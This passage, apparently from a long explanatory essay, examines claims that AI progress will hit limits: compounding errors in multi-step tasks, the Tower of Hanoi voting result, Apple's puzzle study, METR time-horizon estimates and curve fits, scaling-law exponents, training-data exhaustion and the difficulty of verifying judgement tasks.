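Raising a system's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look like almost no progress on a test of short questions, but it lets the system complete tasks ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues then tested how well the assumptions describe real models. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or factual knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

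Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The error rate also rose as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models did worse on turn 100, and making the models larger didn't help.

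In this respect the models were less reliable than LeCun's formula implies. But models that reason before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes, and they could take many more steps in a single turn. Without writing out its steps, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions in a turn, while its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. The theorems about transformers give reason to expect some such difference, since a single pass allows only a fixed number of sequential steps.

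### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that nobody corrects mistakes. It uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

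They used a separate call to a language model for each move, so that no call had to deal with the history of the whole game. They also asked for each move several times and accepted an answer only when it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

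For a model that is right 99% of the time, this works out as follows:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of finishing 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four votes takes about four answers per move on average, so generating four times as many answers turns near-certain failure into near-certain success. Error-correcting codes also rely on redundancy. Meyerson and colleagues completed all the moves without an error, and found that relatively small models without reasoning-specific training were good enough. They also discarded badly formatted answers, because formatting errors often accompany reasoning errors.

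Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model makes the same mistake every time, voting will select that mistake. Meyerson and colleagues also assumed that someone had already divided the task into steps, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi and hard for a task like finding the cause of a disease. Their result refutes the claim that long chains of steps by language models must fail, but it gives forecasters much less information about work that nobody knows how to divide up.

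### Puzzles that defeated reasoning models

Five months earlier, the same puzzle had seemed to show a ceiling. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise a little at a time. There were four:

- the Tower of Hanoi;
- a game of swapping red and blue checkers along a line;
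- a river crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too;
- a set of blocks to restack in a given order.

Shojaee and colleagues took 25 answers from each model at each level of difficulty, allowed the main models up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) per answer, and checked every move with a simulator. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on hard ones. As puzzles neared the difficulty at which reasoning models failed completely, those models wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. They did no better when given an explicit method. The researchers took this as a sign of a "fundamental" limit on how far extra reasoning can help.

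Compounding errors would produce a sudden collapse even if a system became no worse at any single move. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A system that makes a mistake on 1% of its moves would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and ten disks 0.003%. Sinha and colleagues interpret the Apple results this way, noting that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before making a mistake.

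*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects to the tests, partly because they required models to type out every move. If a move takes about 10 tokens, 64,000 tokens are enough for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. This limit can't fully explain the failures, because Meyerson and colleagues describe leading models as reliable only up to five or six disks, and six disks take 63 moves. The reply also suggests that models have some awareness of their limits and may stop early.

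The other objection, that some of the river crossings had no solution, is more damaging to part of the study. With a boat that holds three, at most five pairs can cross under these rules, so a model's failure with six or more pairs was not an error.

Neither objection explains why the models were so inconsistent from one puzzle to another, or why they didn't benefit from being given a method. Those were probably real weaknesses of the models available in early 2025. But a pattern in the results of a handful of models doesn't show that later systems must fail too. For that, the researchers would have needed an argument that also covered later systems.

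Later results went well past the point of collapse, but they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Meyerson and colleagues solved 20 disks, but their system divided the task into steps for the model and added voting. GPT-5 alone carried out 2,100 additions in one go, about twice as many steps as a ten-disk puzzle takes, but addition is a different task.

### An S-curve and the models that followed it

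Other claims of a ceiling come from fitting curves to progress over time. Ge and colleagues at the Wharton School published their S-curve, with a midpoint in June 2025 and a ceiling of a few hours, on 9 February 2026. The latest model in their data was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR had estimated at just under three hours.

In December, METR had already estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 20 February, eleven days after the Wharton paper. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that range is above the ceiling of the fitted curve. Astral Codex Ten listed the Wharton fit first among slowdowns that people had predicted too early, ahead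 of official projections for solar power and birth rates.

The S-curve had matched the earlier data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues had chosen their curve to minimise this error, while METR had not, and an S-curve also has an extra parameter. Both scores measure how well a curve fits data the researchers had already seen. Ge and colleagues pointed out these weaknesses.

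They also proposed a more elaborate model, in which a system's time horizon depends on its basic abilities multiplied by its reasoning skill. Each factor follows its own S-curve, with midpoints in November 2024 and June 2026. This model gives nearly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off, so data could not test it against the exponential until the second half of that year. On METR's seven-month doubling trend, horizons would have reached about six hours by July. A logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint, so the model implies a ceiling of very roughly 12 hours.

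In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported for METR that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a program can check. Because the tasks changed, the comparison with earlier results is loose, but it is hard to see a plateau in these figures. *Position*, a later version of the Wharton paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, still holds that the midpoint has passed.

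Forecasters can also overreact in the other direction. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered this forecast "much too conservative." The November figure was 27 hours, close to the January forecast.

### How precise the time horizons are

METR's estimates of the doubling time vary with the period and the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares its original tasks with a larger set introduced in January 2026:

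| Period | Original tasks | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (with older estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. The new tasks alone could account for the difference between 89 and 110 days, so these figures don't establish that progress has slowed. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

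Long tasks are a particular problem. The January set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks because the best models could already do most of them. In April, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. The essay *How to game the METR plot* complains that 14 prompts had "ruled AI discourse" in 2025. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, notes that the chart stopped with Claude Mythos in May.

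ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human task times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62. Such an error would not affect the doubling time, because it multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

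The data are good evidence that time horizons have grown fast, but poor evidence about how they will change next. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the January version of the data. All four fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts. Ge and colleagues had said much the same, and the failure of their own curve doesn't make them wrong about that. Without some knowledge of the process behind the growth, a forecaster is left with defaults such as Lindy's law.

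Time horizons measure how long tasks take humans, but people also misread them as how long an AI system can work. METR bases these times on people new to the project, who need longer than experienced employees would. A two-hour horizon means that a system has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, not on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

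### Scaling laws and the "wall"

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and their *loss* measures how badly they do it. As developers make models larger and train them on more text, the loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

*N* is the number of adjustable weights in the model and *D* is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the other quantities by fitting the curve to the results of many training runs. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, because even a perfect predictor can't know which of several suitable words a writer will choose.

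The exponents *α* and *β* determine how quickly error falls as resources increase. In *The wall confronting large language models* (2025), Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi argued that the exponents are too small for scaling to feasibly make language models reliable enough for science. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) addresses the same problem.

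The resources needed to reduce error can be calculated from the scaling law, but the law is an empirical pattern that might not continue, and its exponent depends on how researchers fit it. Early fits gave exponents below 0.1, partly because they left out *E*, the part of the error that cannot be removed. Progress looks slower when that part is counted in the total. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) cites a 2022 fit that includes *E* and gives exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for text, which a 2024 reanalysis raised to 0.37. The paper also derives an exponent of 0.5 for text from a theoretical model of data structure, and concludes that models may be able to learn somewhat more efficiently from text than they do now.

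| Exponent for text | Source | Extra text needed to halve the removable loss from limited text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 2022 fit | 12 times as much |
| 0.37 | 2024 reanalysis | 6.5 times as much |
| 0.5 | Theory | 4 times as much |

Coveney and Succi also suggested a likely mechanism for the small exponents, in which the process that lets models learn so much also makes their errors accumulate. They did not prove this, and they thought future AI research could avoid the problem.

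A more basic difficulty is that errors in predicting text are not the same as wrong answers. In the Tower of Hanoi example, taking four votes per move cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 96 million, using the same model and about four times the computing. A mathematician can likewise have a computer check a proof, so an unreliable author can still produce a reliable result. The wall applies to reducing errors by training a larger model on more text, but developers can also reduce them in other ways.

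Some claims of a scaling wall depend on tests that have a maximum score. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) suggests there "may be an intrinsic limit" to how much scaling alone can improve accuracy. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a plot of accuracy against computing power has to flatten even if the models keep improving. METR introduced time horizons partly to avoid this problem, since tasks can always be made longer.

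*Coupled Scaling* (2026) proposes several ways to test whether a flat stretch in a scaling curve is a real floor. If longer training restores the old rate of improvement, the obstacle was temporary. If a differently structured model does better on the same data, the obstacle came from the original design. A floor becomes plausible only when several well-chosen designs converge on it over a wide range of budgets. Until then, a claimed limit applies only to the task, design and range of budgets tested.

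### Running out of text

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI predicted that, if trends continued, developers would be training models on nearly all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

This is a time-to-ceiling calculation like the one for silicon cells. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 300 trillion words of usable text, that the largest model uses 15 trillion, and that this amount doubles every year. It can double log₂(20), or about 4.3, times, so the text runs out in a little over four years. If the stock is twice as large, it lasts one year longer. The supply of human-written text is finite, and growing use must eventually exhaust it, but the predicted date depends on an extrapolated growth rate and an estimate of how much text is worth using.

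The forecast period has begun, and time horizons are still growing. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, since it was about human-written text, not ability. Developers have found other things to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The attempts are new training material that no person had to write. Astral Codex Ten describes researchers as repeatedly inventing ways to generate data to overcome such limits, but asks how long they can continue.

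### Why progress might still slow

The strongest argument that AI progress will slow rests on the fact that reinforcement learning needs a program that can check the answers. Checking is easy in programming and mathematics, but much harder for a choice of research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. If recent progress has come mainly from reinforcement learning, it should be fastest where checking is easy.

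Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other kinds of task might not have sped up similarly. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that when progress was easy to verify, AI agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an opponent.

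METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The gap looks even wider in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times Naam's estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October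 than the forecasts implied.

An 80% threshold may exaggerate the gap, because some work tasks are impossible or badly described. If 15% are flawed in this way, a system has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are, no system can reach it. Naam's essay discusses this objection. OpenAI's figures are more encouraging at a lower threshold. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

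Models are also improving at tasks that need judgement. A year ago, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and it rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar." There is good evidence that models do worse on hard-to-check work than on easily checked work, but only weak evidence that their progress on hard-to-check work has stopped.

The rest of the case is economic. Reinforcement learning may have given developers a one-off gain. Raising its share of training computation from 1% to 50% gives it fifty times as much computation without a larger budget, but going from 50% to 100% would only double that amount. After that, growth has to come from better methods or higher total spending. Spending can't increase tenfold every few years for long, and if Dettmers is right about chips, each dollar will buy less additional computing than it used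 to.

On this account, time horizons on checkable tasks would start to double more slowly within a few years, and abilities that are hard to check would lag further behind. The argument includes no level at which progress would stop, and a new training method could postpone the slowdown, as reasoning models did after 2024. The prediction about hard-to-check work may also be difficult to test. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November results, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.
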